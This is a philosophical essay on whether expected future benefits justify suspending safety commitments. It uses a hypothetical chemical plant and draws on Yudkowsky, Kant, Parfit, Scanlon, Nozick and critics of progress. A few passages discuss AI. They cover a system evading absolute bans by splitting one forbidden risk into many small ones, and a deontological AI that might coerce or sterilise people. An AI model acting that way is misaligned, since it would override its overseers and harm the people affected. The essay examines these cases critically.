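Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, gives a reason to doubt that people can judge when breaking a commitment would do more good. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (Yudkowsky, 2008) begins with revolutionaries who sincerely believe they are better than the corrupt rulers they want to replace. Once in power, they become corrupt too, although they never planned to. Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation is that people whose ancestors gained from seizing power have inherited a tendency to see good reasons for seizing it and a tendency to exploit it once they have it.

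He compares this to running on corrupted hardware. If a mind is biased towards its own power, taking power will seem righteous to it whether or not it would help anyone else. The feeling that an exception is justified is therefore weak evidence that it is. Introspection doesn't help much, because a biased judgement feels like simply seeing how things are, so someone told that an exception only seems beneficial will answer that it really is.

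Yudkowsky concludes that people who know about the bias should adopt a rule against the behaviour it produces, and that the rule must hold even when breaking it seems best. His example is a rule against cheating to gain power, which people keep for their tribe's sake even when cheating looks better for the tribe. Such a rule makes sense, despite sounding paradoxical, if most people who think their case is an exception are wrong.

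He then considers the philosopher's case in which killing one person is certain to save five. Someone might refuse to answer because no human being could be that certain. Yudkowsky considers this reply a dodge, since circumstances can force such choices on people. He regards prohibitions on killing or cheating as consequentialism applied one level up, to the question of how biased people should make decisions, rather than as right in themselves. He thinks a well-designed AI might not need them if its estimates were well calibrated and power had no tendency to corrupt it. Creatures that overestimated the harm their self-interested acts did to others would need the opposite rule, because without it they might not dare to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

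#### Sincere exceptions and companies

The argument applies most to sincere people. Unlike a liar, who knows she has invented her emergency, Yudkowsky's revolutionaries believe in theirs. The owner's sincerity about the medicine therefore does little to show that she is right. It doesn't show that she is wrong either, and an owner who is sincere and correct will find the argument frustrating, because she can't tell from the inside whether she is correct or sincerely mistaken. She can still offer evidence that people with nothing to gain can check, such as trial results or an outside estimate of the risk of a release.

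The argument is also weaker when the person making the exception would lose by it. If the owner would lose money by making the medicine and get no credit for it, she has less reason to distrust her conviction. Bias can also favour keeping a commitment. A rival manufacturer may profit if the plant stays idle, and an inspector may be too cautious if people would blame him for a leak but never for a missing medicine.

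It is less obvious how the argument applies to a company, which has no inherited taste for power. But its managers have ordinary human biases, and their shares or careers may depend on the decision. Colleagues can correct one another's mistakes if those mistakes differ, but they are much less likely to if they all gain from the same answer or if the people who doubted the project have already left. A company can also pay someone to argue against the suspension or let outsiders see its data, which a single mind can't easily do for itself. All of this requires only that people who stand to gain from an exception see good reasons for one too often, so it doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's evolutionary story.

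### How often a declared emergency is real

Suppose that the owner of a plant like this one faces 1,000 occasions on which she might want to suspend her pledge. In 50 of them, or 5%, there is a real emergency, meaning that suspending the pledge would in fact do more good than harm. She recognises most of these and declares an emergency in 90% of them, which is 45. But she also declares one in 30% of the other 950 cases, which is 285. Of her 330 declarations, only 45 are correct:

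$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{declared})=\frac{0.05\times0.90}{0.05\times0.90+0.95\times0.30}\approx 14\%.$$

These rates are invented, but the result doesn't require the owner to be dishonest or even especially careless. She judges 71% of all the occasions correctly, but most of her declarations are false because real emergencies are rare, so she has many more chances to declare one wrongly than rightly.

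Her declaration raises the probability of a real emergency from 5% to 14%, because she is three times as likely to declare one when it is real than when it is not. If she became equally convinced whether or not the emergency was real, her conviction would give the neighbours no reason to raise the probability above 5%.

An independent judge who recognises as many real emergencies but raises fewer false alarms makes a large difference. The table also includes a stricter judge, and an arrangement where the owner must declare an emergency before the independent judge reviews it.

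| Who decides | Declared when real | Declared when not real | Share of declarations that are real | Real emergencies missed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | 90% | 30% | 14% | 5 |
| An independent judge | 90% | 5% | 49% | 5 |
| A stricter judge | 70% | 1% | 79% | 15 |
| The owner, then the independent judge | 81% | 1.5% | 74% | 9 or 10 |

The last row assumes that the owner and the judge make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic if the judge sees only the evidence the owner supplies. If she approved 20% of the owner's false alarms instead of 5%, the share of approved suspensions that respond to real emergencies would fall from 74% to about 42%. The stricter judge allows only nine or ten false suspensions, but she also refuses suspension in 15 real emergencies, and a consequentialist has to count the people who die in those.

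Accepting every declaration could still be worthwhile for the neighbours, even though each has only a 14% chance of being right. There are 285 false declarations for every 45 real ones, so the net benefit of a suspension in a real emergency would have to be more than about 6.3 times its net harm in a false one. With the independent judge, a ratio of about 1.1 would be enough. A claim of enormous benefits can therefore justify a suspension even when the person making it is usually wrong. Very large goods cause the same difficulty for the expected-value rule.

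A consequentialist can reply that the rates will change once people know which claims succeed. If anyone who promises a large enough benefit can get a suspension, more people will promise one. If the owner's false-alarm rate doubled to 60%, only 7% of her declarations would be real, and the benefit would have to be nearly 13 times the harm to justify a suspension. This is a good reason to assess the policy of accepting such claims rather than each claim separately, and to care about who may declare an exemption.

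### Expecting to do good later

In what psychologists call moral licensing, people who have done something good then behave worse than they otherwise would, as if they had earned permission. Cascio and Plant (2015), in *Prospective moral licensing*, tested whether expecting to do good has the same effect. If it does, the owner's plan to save patients might make her more relaxed about her neighbours' safety, whether or not she thinks the medicine justifies the risk.

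Pacific Standard's *Planning to Do Good Tomorrow Gives Us Permission to Be Bad Today* describes one of four studies, which involved 94 undergraduates, none of them Black. The researchers asked some of the students whether they would give blood at a drive in the next few weeks, and treated the 25 who said yes as the "moral" group. Another 29 answered a question with no moral content, and 27 received no request. The students then rated their agreement with 20 statements about Black people, some of them openly racist. Those who had agreed to give blood expressed more prejudice than those in either of the other groups.

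In the other three studies, the good deed was skipping a meal to raise money for the Red Cross. Two of them measured whether participants preferred a white job candidate to a Black one, and the third measured stereotypes. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) lists the effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. The three fundraiser studies each compared 51 to 86 people and had effects of 0.54 to 0.66. The blood-drive comparison covered 54 people and had an effect of 1.26. An effect that large would put the average person in the "moral" group above about 90% of the controls, which is hard to believe for a single question about giving blood.

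The "moral" group in the blood-drive study contained only students who said yes, so they may have differed from the others before they were asked. Expressing prejudice on a questionnaire is also very different from running a plant without its containment. And the good deed in the study was unrelated to the prejudice, whereas the owner gives the medicine as her reason for taking the risk.

#### What replications found

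Reviewers at first took moral licensing to be well established. Effron and Conway (2015), in *When virtue leads to villainy*, called it reliable but modest, and listed planning to do good among its causes. Blanken and colleagues combined 91 comparisons covering 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31. Reliably detecting an effect of that size takes about 165 people in each group, far more than Cascio and Plant had. Published studies tended to find larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that studies finding no effect often went unpublished.

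*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014), by Blanken, van de Ven, Zeelenberg and Meijers, repeated experiments in which people who wrote about their own good traits later gave less to charity or cooperated less. None of the three attempts, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, confirmed the effect. *Licensing via Credentials*, a preregistered replication of the 2001 experiment that started the field, summarises attempts to correct the combined results for unpublished failures. One method reduces the average effect to 0.18, and another to −0.05, effectively zero. The replication appears at PCI Registered Reports under the heading *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, though an earlier large project had reproduced the 2001 result with a smaller effect.

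Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test, which they presented at a conference as *Moral Licensing*. They chose studies at random from the literature and repeated them online with samples 2.5 times the original size. Licensing had appeared in 73% of the original findings, but it appeared in only 8% of the 25 repeated findings. Another 20% showed the opposite, with people behaving better after a good deed, and 72% showed no effect.

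The failures may have occurred because nobody was watching the participants, rather than because of chance and selective publication. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correction for publication bias, the effect was about 0.51 when someone was clearly watching the participants and about zero when nobody was. The authors suggest that people rely more on their good reputation with others than on their own sense of having been good, which would explain why online studies find so little effect. It didn't clearly matter whether participants had done the good deed, remembered it or only intended it. But the figure for observed participants comes from just 11 effects and 546 people, with an uncertainty range of zero to 0.79.

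*Influences of Past Moral Behavior* (Ferguson et al., 2024) combined 217 effects from 31,242 participants and found reliable licensing only in studies that measured bad behaviour, such as cheating, and not in those that measured a drop in good behaviour. This fits the case for distrusting exceptions a little better. So does the result about observation, since organisations make their promises in public. Even so, the evidence is too weak to support the claim that people who plan to do great good become careless in the meantime. The false-alarm argument does not need that claim, because ordinary self-interest is enough to make an owner see too many emergencies.

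### Harm for the sake of the long-term future

The question is especially pressing for longtermists, who hold that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. William MacAskill, one of the philosophers who developed the view, rejects doing harm for the sake of that future in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He writes that naive calculations in favour of a harmful act are almost never correct in practice. He also writes that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome, and that people who are unsure which moral theory is true should respect limits on doing harm.

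Three months after the book came out, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had funded longtermist causes, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. People still disagree about whether he committed the fraud to help those causes or for ordinary reasons. Within days of the collapse, someone posted on the Effective Altruism Forum insisting that good ends did not excuse fraud, and linked to Yudkowsky's essay.

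Critics think longtermism could still be used to justify breaking commitments. Peter Singer, a utilitarian sympathetic to much of MacAskill's work, warned in *The Hinge of History* (2021) that a focus on human extinction could make present problems seem trivial and justify almost anything that improved the odds of survival. MacAskill's point about naive calculations doesn't fully answer this, because a longtermist can multiply even a tiny chance of being right by trillions of future lives.

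The best consequentialist reply is that mistaken calculations can also damage the future. If the owner's reasoning is wrong, the result may be a disaster or a general loss of trust in safety pledges, and longtermists have to multiply those harms by the same trillions. So they have no reason to assume that a tiny chance of being right yields a net benefit. But this reply makes the refusal depend on estimates that nobody can make with much confidence, and someone with different estimates could reach the opposite answer. MacAskill's claim that harming people may be wrong even when it has the best results would support a firmer refusal, but a person who counts only results cannot accept it.

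## Consent, rights and using people as a means

To someone who counts only results, the plant's neighbours have no complaint of their own against a suspension that turns out for the best. The fifth premise of the future-benefit argument also claims that the suspension does not wrong the people who bear the risk. Neighbours who disagree will probably say that the owner is using them. That charge goes back to Immanuel Kant's Formula of Humanity, which tells people to treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means".

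### Using someone merely as a means

Most ways of using people are harmless, as when a diner uses a waiter to get a meal. Kant objects to using people "merely" as means. Samuel Kerstein surveys what that word adds in *Treating Persons as Means*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Kant's own example is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing he never will. Kant says the lender cannot possibly agree to this treatment, and most later accounts try to explain that remark.

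Onora O'Neill takes "cannot" literally. On her account, a person can consent to something only if refusing would stop it. The lender can't refuse because he doesn't know what is happening, and the victim of a mugging loses her wallet whatever she says. This possible-consent account explains well what is wrong with deceiving and coercing people. But some people who can't refuse seem to have no grievance. A jogger who has collapsed in a park can't refuse resuscitation, and a man who misleads his sister-in-law so that she won't give away his wife's surprise party leaves her no chance to refuse.

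On a second reading, it is wrong to use people without their actual consent. Pauline Kleingeld's *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* (2020) defends a stricter version. She imagines a genocidal dictator who picks prisoners for dangerous medical experiments. One of them, a convinced utilitarian, sincerely agrees because the results will help many other people. The dictator laughs and treats him like the rest. Kleingeld thinks it would be odd to say that the dictator uses everyone except him merely as a means. Her test therefore concerns the agent's reasoning. The agent must, as a matter of principle, make her use of people conditional on their genuine consent. Kleingeld doesn't regard the jogger as a counterexample, because the rescuer is helping the jogger, not using her. A harder case in Kerstein's survey is an unconscious patient whom a doctor enters in a study because only the experimental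 treatment could save him.

Derek Parfit's *What We Could Rationally Will* (2002) covers much of the same material as chapter 9 of his later book *On What Matters*. He thought that people who treat someone merely as a means regard her as a tool and would do anything to her that served their aims. A gangster who would rob a coffee seller if it were worth the trouble treats her merely as a means even when he pays, although paying is not wrong. Parfit's mother once met bandits whose principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, and who let her choose which of her two rings to give up. They may have acted wrongly, but they didn't treat her merely as a means.

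Parfit also held that someone does not treat people merely as means if she is committed to treating them only in ways to which they could rationally consent, meaning ways they would have sufficient reason to accept if they knew the facts. In a case he called Bridge, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone drops a woman named White through a trapdoor onto the track, which will kill her. White could rationally give her life for five others, so someone who kills her without her agreement need not be treating her merely as a means. Kerstein points out that, by the same reasoning, a surgeon who kills a healthy man and uses his organs to save five patients need not be treating him merely as a means.

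*On What Matters* offers several versions of the principle that we must not treat people merely as a means. The blog post *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* (2013) concludes that none of these versions rules out anything controversial. It suggests forbidding any act incompatible with fully appreciating a person as an end in herself, but concedes that Kantians and utilitarians would each read their own views into that phrase.

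In the lectures, Parfit concluded that the ban on treating people merely as means is about attitudes. He thought harming people without their consent is wrong if the harm is unnecessary for any good aim or too great in proportion to it. So the owner still has to ask whether the pledge really blocks the medicine and whether the medicine is worth the risk. Anyone who thinks that killing White is plainly wrong will want a firmer limit. Kleingeld's account provides one, but it applies only if the owner is using her neighbours.

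### Whether the plant uses its neighbours

Kerstein has defended a definition on which a person uses someone if she deliberately does something to or with him to reach a goal and intends his presence or participation to help. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony does not use the spectator, who was only in the way. A pilot who bombs enemy soldiers does not use the bystanders he expects to hurt, either. The owner is in much the same position as the pilot, because her neighbours contribute nothing to the medicine and she would make just as much of it if they all moved away.

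Under the doctrine of double effect, this difference is morally important. A person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect when she may not cause the same harm as an end or as a means. The good must still be proportionate to the harm. Michael Walzer, writing about war, added that soldiers must try to reduce the harm to civilians, even if this requires some sacrifice from them. An owner who relies on double effect should therefore be able to say what she is giving up for her neighbours. She might, for example, pay for them to live elsewhere during the six months.

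Now suppose the owner wants to find out how much of the medicine people can safely inhale. She releases some over the town without warning and counts the hospital admissions. The added risk to each neighbour may be the same as before, but now their exposure produces the result she wants. Kleingeld mentions secret medical experiments as a standard example of using people merely as means. The owner could still protest that she doesn't intend to harm anyone, since she would be happy if nobody fell ill. A version of double effect that rules out only intended harm gives no good grounds for rejecting this defence.

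Warren Quinn revised the doctrine of double effect in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989). He asked whether an agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves her purpose, and whether they are harmed through it. His test requires that she intend their involvement, but not that she intend the harm. In his example, doctors short of supplies leave some patients with a dangerous disease untreated, either because the same supplies will cure more people who are easier to treat or because the doctors want to watch how the disease develops. Either choice may benefit the same number of people. But the study makes use of the untreated patients, whereas harm to them is only a side effect of saving supplies. Quinn thought the study much harder to justify because it forces people to serve a purpose they have not accepted.

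Quinn's test rules out the secret release over the town but not the ordinary suspension. Other suspensions are less clear. A company that skips its usual checks partly to find out how a product fails in public benefits from the exposure itself. An owner who hides the broken shell so that nobody will go to court treats her neighbours as obstacles, like the spectator on the balcony, but she does it by deceiving them. An owner who made the pledge only to get a building permit, and always meant to drop it once it became expensive, is like Kant's borrower, because she was already using the town's trust as a tool when she made the pledge.

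### Imposed risk and broken assurance

The neighbours of an honest owner should therefore drop the charge that she is using them, but they have other complaints. Suppose the owner of an identical plant in a second town never promised anything. If she runs it without the shell, her neighbours bear the same added risk for the sake of strangers, and they can object to that even though she has broken no pledge. Drivers also impose risks on strangers, but the risk from any one journey is far smaller, and most of the people who bear it benefit from the roads.

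In the first town, the neighbours can also complain that the owner gave them an assurance and then withdrew it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a principle for such cases in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Roughly, if one person deliberately leads another to expect that she will do something, knowing that he wants to be assured of it, she must do it unless he releases her or she has a special justification. Saving many lives might be a special justification, but under the principle the owner must show that she has one. Her neighbours can also release her from the assurance, a power that people in the second town never had.

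People who relied on the pledge, for example by buying houses near the plant, have a stronger complaint. The town council may also have dropped a bylaw requiring a second containment because the pledge seemed to make it unnecessary. Suspending the pledge would then take away a protection that the neighbours would otherwise have had by law. They could complain about this even if nothing leaked, and even if engineers later found that there had been no extra danger, though their complaint would then be much less serious.

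### When everyone's prospects improve

Scanlon's contractualism also offers a way to judge the complaint about risk. It holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person objects only on their own behalf, so many small complaints do not add up to a large one. Contractualists disagree about risk. Some count the full harm that a victim will suffer, while others multiply that harm by each person's chance of suffering it.

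Johann Frick defends the second approach, known as ex ante contractualism, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children would die, but the second vaccine is the better bet for every child, so Frick thinks nobody could reasonably object to it. He then imagines a vaccine that would fail in 1,000 children whom doctors can already identify from their genes. These children could object, because they would face certain death so that others could walk normally.

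The plant's neighbours face a risk and get nothing in return. But suppose that an epidemic threatens the town itself, that each neighbour has a 5% chance of dying from it, and that the medicine has a 25% chance of stopping it. The suspension would then lower each neighbour's risk of death from the disease by 1.25 percentage points and add 0.95 points of risk from the plant. Everyone would be slightly safer, and on Frick's view nobody could object to the risk. They could still object that the owner hadn't asked for their consent.

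Sophia Reibetanz gave a reason to reject this view in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998). If a policy is sure to kill someone, that person's complaint should count in full, because a death is no less bad when nobody knows in advance whose it will be. This argument has limited force against running a single plant without its shell, which has a 99% chance of harming nobody. But if a hundred plants ran without their shells at the same risk, the chance of at least one release would be about 63%. Someone who agrees with Reibetanz could therefore object more strongly to a policy of allowing such suspensions than to any one of them.

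On Frick's view, what is permissible also depends heavily on what the decision-maker knows. If a genetic test could show which children the second vaccine would fail, a government could keep that vaccine permissible by not running the test. Similarly, an owner who never studied the local winds could tell the whole town that everyone gains, even though any release would drift over the same few streets.

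A further objection is that, before the draw, everyone might stand to gain from a lottery that forces a few people into fatal medical experiments whose results save many others. Frick replies that each step of such a scheme must be justifiable to each person, given what people know at that step. Once the lottery has picked its victims, nobody can justify the experiment to them. This seems right, and it also applies to a suspension that lasts for months. If the owner learns halfway through that the danger is greater than she thought, she can't justify continuing on the grounds that her neighbours would have accepted the original odds.

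Comparing complaints one by one can also favour the owner too easily. In the original case, a patient who is certain to die without the medicine, and has a 25% chance of surviving with it, loses far more from a refusal than any neighbour loses from an added risk of 0.95 percentage points. The comparison is the same if there is only one patient, even though running the plant would then cause 9.5 expected deaths and save only 0.25 expected lives. Contractualists can reply that endangering people needs a stronger justification than failing to save them, or that the total number of deaths matters for reasons outside their theory. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean ex ante complaints can't be the only test.

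Improving everyone's prospects is also much harder than improving the average. In Bostrom's model, the launch that kills 96% of people raises average remaining life to 56 years. But a healthy 20-year-old who could otherwise expect another 60 years would lose four years of expected life, so she could object even on Frick's view.

### Asking the people at risk

A neighbour who knows the facts and freely releases the owner can hardly complain about the suspension later. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to surgery also raises the question of consent. One reader objected that his analysis ignored the patient's preferences and left the timing of the operation to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever ought to make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but a surgeon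 normally needs permission to operate even when the odds are excellent. Surgery is also unusually simple because the patient who takes the risk gets the benefit, whereas the plant endangers one group to help another. In Bostrom's comparison, the patient is humanity, about eight billion people who disagree with one another.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a taxi driver. The driver is driving a family of three when a bridge ahead begins to lift. He offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. When Häggström wrote, Altman was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. Nobody had reliable odds of a catastrophe from GPT-5, and far more was at stake, both good and bad. Unlike the driver, Altman had asked few or none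 of the people whose lives he might be risking. Häggström thinks all of these differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

The passengers can refuse easily because five minutes matter so little. Suppose instead that one of them is having a heart attack and the hospital is on the other side. Jumping might then be a reasonable gamble, but the driver should still ask the others, and if one refuses he should let her out before he tries it. The plant's owner can do something similar by paying reluctant neighbours to move away for six months, but a developer whose system might kill everyone can't, because there would be nowhere safe for people to go.

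Häggström doesn't conclude that everyone must agree. If everyone had a veto, one objector could stop any project that affected the public, and technological progress would halt. But he also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks anything less than a right to opt out should not be called informed consent. Parfit rejected a general veto too. In one of his cases, rescuers at a collapsed building can save either a stranger's life or your leg, and they don't need your permission to save the stranger.

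A promise changes this because it gives particular people the power to insist that it be kept. If the owner pledged to each of 100 households separately and 99 release her, she is still bound to the last. If she pledged to the town as a whole, the council could perhaps release her on everyone's behalf. Public safety commitments often leave unclear who they were made to, so it is hard to say who could consent to suspending them.

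For AI, Häggström wants collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. He says nothing like this exists at present. Such a vote would give a decision far more legitimacy than a company's board can, but people who were outvoted and people in other countries still wouldn't have consented. For example, a majority of the town might gladly let the plant run if it endangered only the streets beside it.

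People can also consent in advance. In Parfit's example, people having surgery before anaesthetics existed agreed beforehand to be held down, because they knew that pain would distort their judgement. While the shell is still working, the neighbours could likewise accept an escape clause for a severe epidemic. Their agreement would mean more than agreement given after the shell has failed, when anyone who refuses looks heartless towards the patients.

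Consent of either kind covers only the risk that people were told about. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. People who accepted that risk once would not have agreed to a separate 2% risk from each new model, which would reduce humanity's chance of survival to below one half after 35 releases.

### Rights as side constraints

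Robert Nozick gave rights a stronger role in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He called them side constraints because they limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. He contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", in which the goal is to keep the total number of rights violations as low as possible. In his example, a mob will kill and burn its way through part of a town unless someone punishes an innocent man. Punishing him would reduce the number of violations, but if his right is a side constraint, nobody may do it.

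The owner could make a similar argument about pledges. Suppose she knows that three other owners will start running their plants without containment unless she supplies the medicine first. Breaking her own pledge would prevent three other breaches. Under a utilitarianism of rights, she should go ahead, whereas Nozick would say her pledge governs how she may treat her own neighbours and doesn't require her to minimise broken pledges everywhere.

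Many philosophers find this puzzling, because if broken pledges are so bad, it seems better to have fewer of them. Nozick's answer was that people lead separate lives. No larger being gains when some people lose so that others can benefit, and the safety of three other towns doesn't compensate the owner's neighbours for what they lose. This explains why her neighbours would still have a complaint. It explains less well why their complaint should prevail, since people in the other three towns lead separate lives too.

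Several philosophers cited in D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* think that someone may violate a few rights now if she would otherwise violate more of them later. An owner might argue that without six months of sales she will go bankrupt and neglect the shell for years. But she would be excusing one breach by predicting others that she could decide not to commit.

Side constraints are also hard to apply to risk. Forbidding any chance of killing someone would rule out driving, but forbidding only acts that are certain to kill would let the owner run her plant. Nozick considered letting people impose some risks as long as they compensated those affected. He also left open whether side constraints hold when keeping them would be catastrophic.

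Philosophers who study AI face the same problem in choosing which rules to build into machines. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues for absolute bans on acts such as mass killing, because an AI system that concludes it should kill millions of people is more likely to have faulty goals than to be correct. He would have the system round the expected seriousness of a violation to the nearest unit, so that a slight risk counts as zero and the system can weigh the benefits. A system could evade this by splitting one forbidden risk into many small ones, so he suggests making the rounding stricter as the system takes more risks. D’Alessandro doubts that a system following deontological rules would be safe. Many deontological theories treat harming people as much worse than failing to benefit them. Since everyone who is born suffers some harm, a powerful AI system that followed such a theory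 might decide that having children is wrong and try to persuade people to stop, or even sterilise them. He recommends putting safety before morality where the two conflict and a catastrophe is possible, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction.

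## Treating the present as a stage on the way to the future

The plant's medicine would help patients who are alive now. In other future-benefit arguments, the beneficiaries will be born after many of the people who bear the burden have died. People who argue this way often call the present a transition or a foundation and expect others to put up with conditions that nobody would accept as permanent. Critics have attacked this habit since the eighteenth century. Most of them were thinking of revolutions or theories of historical progress, but their objections also apply to a company or government that lowers a protection on the way to something better.

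### Kant's unfinished building

In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant argued that human beings can fully develop their reason only as a species. Nobody lives long enough to do it alone, so each generation has to pass on what it has learned. Kant admitted it was strange that earlier generations seem to toil only so that later ones can put up a higher building, and that only the last of them get to live in it. But he thought this was unavoidable for a species whose members are rational but mortal.

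Johann Gottfried Herder, a former student of Kant's, had complained ten years earlier that theories of progress turn earlier generations into mere means to the happiness of later ones. *Kant's Theory of Progress* (McCloughan, 2003) separates two pictures that readers of Kant tend to confuse. In the milder one, every generation benefits from its own work and leaves a little more to the next. In the harsher one, early generations only build and later ones only live in the building. McCloughan thinks the harsher picture is what troubled Kant, because the building is a lasting peace between states and much of the work of building it is done through wars. The people who die in those wars don't intend to build anything and never see the peace.

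McCloughan replies on Kant's behalf that early generations also develop their abilities, so Nature doesn't treat them merely as means. This is a fair answer for a farmer who invents a better plough, but it offers little to a soldier killed at nineteen, who had little time to develop his abilities.

The charge of using people also requires someone who uses them. In his essay, Kant names only Nature in that role, and McCloughan points out that Kant doesn't expect Nature to behave morally. When a board or a ministry decides that people now should bear a burden for people later, the board or ministry can be blamed.

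### Herzen's caryatids

The Russian socialist Alexander Herzen gave this complaint its best-known image in *From the Other Shore*, a book about the failed revolutions of 1848. A speaker in one of its dialogues asks whether people alive today must be "caryatids supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". (Caryatids are statues of women used as columns in some Greek buildings.) The speaker also compares people today to galley slaves, knee-deep in mud, who drag a barge with the words "progress in the future" on its bows. He says that an infinitely distant goal is a trap and that a goal should be nearer, such as the worker's wage or the pleasure of the work.

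The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin did much to make Herzen known in English. In a 1979 essay in The New York Review of Books, Berlin presents Herzen as the enemy of anyone who excuses killing thousands of people now by promising happiness to millions later. The deaths are certain, but the happiness may never come, because people can't predict the distant future.

*From the Other Shore* only partly supports this portrait. *The Invisible Future* (2025), a blog essay, points out that the speaker who mentions the caryatids also looks forward to a revolution that will destroy the old world as completely as Pompeii, killing the innocent along with the guilty. The speaker argues that each generation is complete in itself, and concludes that its destruction needs no justification from what comes after. Where Herzen speaks for himself, he admits that he can't describe the socialism he hopes for,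 but defends setting out anyway by saying that Columbus would never have sailed if he had insisted on knowing where he was going.

It's also unclear how far any speaker represents Herzen. Togawa, in *ゲルツェンの『向う岸から』について*, a Japanese study of the book, argues that readers shouldn't identify Herzen with the middle-aged realist of the dialogues, despite what he wrote in his autobiography. Berlin reports that Dostoevsky praised Herzen for giving his opponent such strong arguments, and that Herzen replied that this was the whole point.

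Other passages fit Berlin's reading better. Parthé (2014), in *Vivos voco*, quotes a speaker in the book who says that history has no libretto, or script that people have to follow. Herzen returned to this idea in 1860, writing that people can change the pattern in history's carpet. Without a script, nobody can excuse present cruelty by saying that history requires it. The later essays in *From the Other Shore* also attack the cult of martyrdom and insist that the republic exists for people, rather than the other way round.

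Herzen was probably drawn both ways. Kantor, in *The Tragedy of Herzen, or Seduction by Radicalism*, notes that both liberals and Bolsheviks invoked his name. Berlin's argument is no weaker if it is mostly his own, but Herzen's authority adds little to it.

### From Ivan Karamazov to Hans Jonas

In Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov tells his brother Alyosha about a general who set his hounds on an eight-year-old serf boy while the boy's mother watched. Believers had told Ivan that such suffering would make sense in a final harmony at the end of time. Ivan answers that he hasn't suffered merely to manure the soil of somebody else's harmony. Seeing the harmony himself wouldn't satisfy him either, because nothing that happens later can make up for the boy's suffering. He says the mother may forgive the general for her own pain but has no right to forgive him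 for her son's. Ivan then asks Alyosha whether he would torture one child to make all of humanity happy, and Alyosha says no.

Nikolai Berdyaev, a religious philosopher whom the Soviet government expelled in 1922, made a similar complaint about secular progress. In *The Meaning of History* (1923), he wrote that belief in progress reduces every generation to a means to a last, happy generation that will feast on the graves of its ancestors. He thought history could be just only if the dead could share in its outcome, which would take a resurrection. Readers who don't expect a resurrection can still accept his claim that progress gives the dead no share in its benefits.

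Karl Popper's objections in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) were more practical. A planner who wants to rebuild a whole society needs a long time and a great deal of power. Reform on that scale hurts many people, so the planner will learn to ignore complaints, including the reasonable ones that show the plan is going wrong. The next generation may not even want the society the planner had in mind. Popper recommended fighting the worst existing evils one at a time, since people agree more readily about what is making them miserable than about what would make them happy. He held that each generation, including the present one, has a claim not to be made unhappy when that can be avoided.

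In *The Rebel* (1951), Albert Camus accused the revolutionaries of his time of postponing morality. He argued that if only the end of history can show which acts were right, nobody has a standard for condemning a murder today. He wrote that real generosity towards the future means giving everything to the present.

Hans Jonas wrote *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) partly against the utopianism of Ernst Bloch, a Marxist philosopher whose *The Principle of Hope* described human beings as unfinished and history as the path to what they might become. Jonas answered that real human beings have existed all along, with all their faults, and that no past age was merely preparation for a later one. But he also thought that people now have a duty to ensure that humanity continues. In his view, a leader may take enormous risks to prevent a terrible future but not to bring about a wonderful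 one, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

These writers share a target, but they attack it for several different reasons. Some of those reasons are much better than others.

### Certain losses and uncertain gains

Berlin's contrast between certain suffering and uncertain happiness is the easiest of these objections to answer. A vaccination is certain to hurt and may never benefit the patient, yet it can be worth having. The future-benefit argument already allows for uncertainty because it is based only on the expected good. In the plant example, the suffering is uncertain too.

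The objection is stronger when the goal is far away, because a distant goal usually depends on many things going right. If a plan needs ten steps and each has a 90% chance of succeeding, the whole plan has about a 35% chance of working, assuming the steps don't affect one another. With an 80% chance per step, that falls to about 11%. A planner who feels confident about every step can therefore be badly wrong about the plan. Popper's point about successors adds another step, because the people who reach the goal also have to want it.

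Columbus took a smaller gamble than Herzen suggests, because he expected to reach Asia and could have turned back. A person who asks for sacrifices but can't describe the goal can't estimate the chance of reaching it, or even tell whether things are going in the right direction. *The Invisible Future* concludes that such a person has no right to demand sacrifices from the living. This seems correct, and a suspension of safety commitments can fail in the same way. If it is to last "until we have transformed medicine", neighbours have nothing to check, as they would if the terms were "six months, to make this medicine for these patients".

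### People who pay and people who gain

Ivan and Berdyaev would object even if the happy future were guaranteed, because one group is harmed and another benefits. Nozick had the same objection in mind when he said that people lead separate lives. Time makes this worse in one respect, because people born in 200 years can't compensate anyone alive today, while the patients who take the plant's medicine could compensate the neighbours afterwards.

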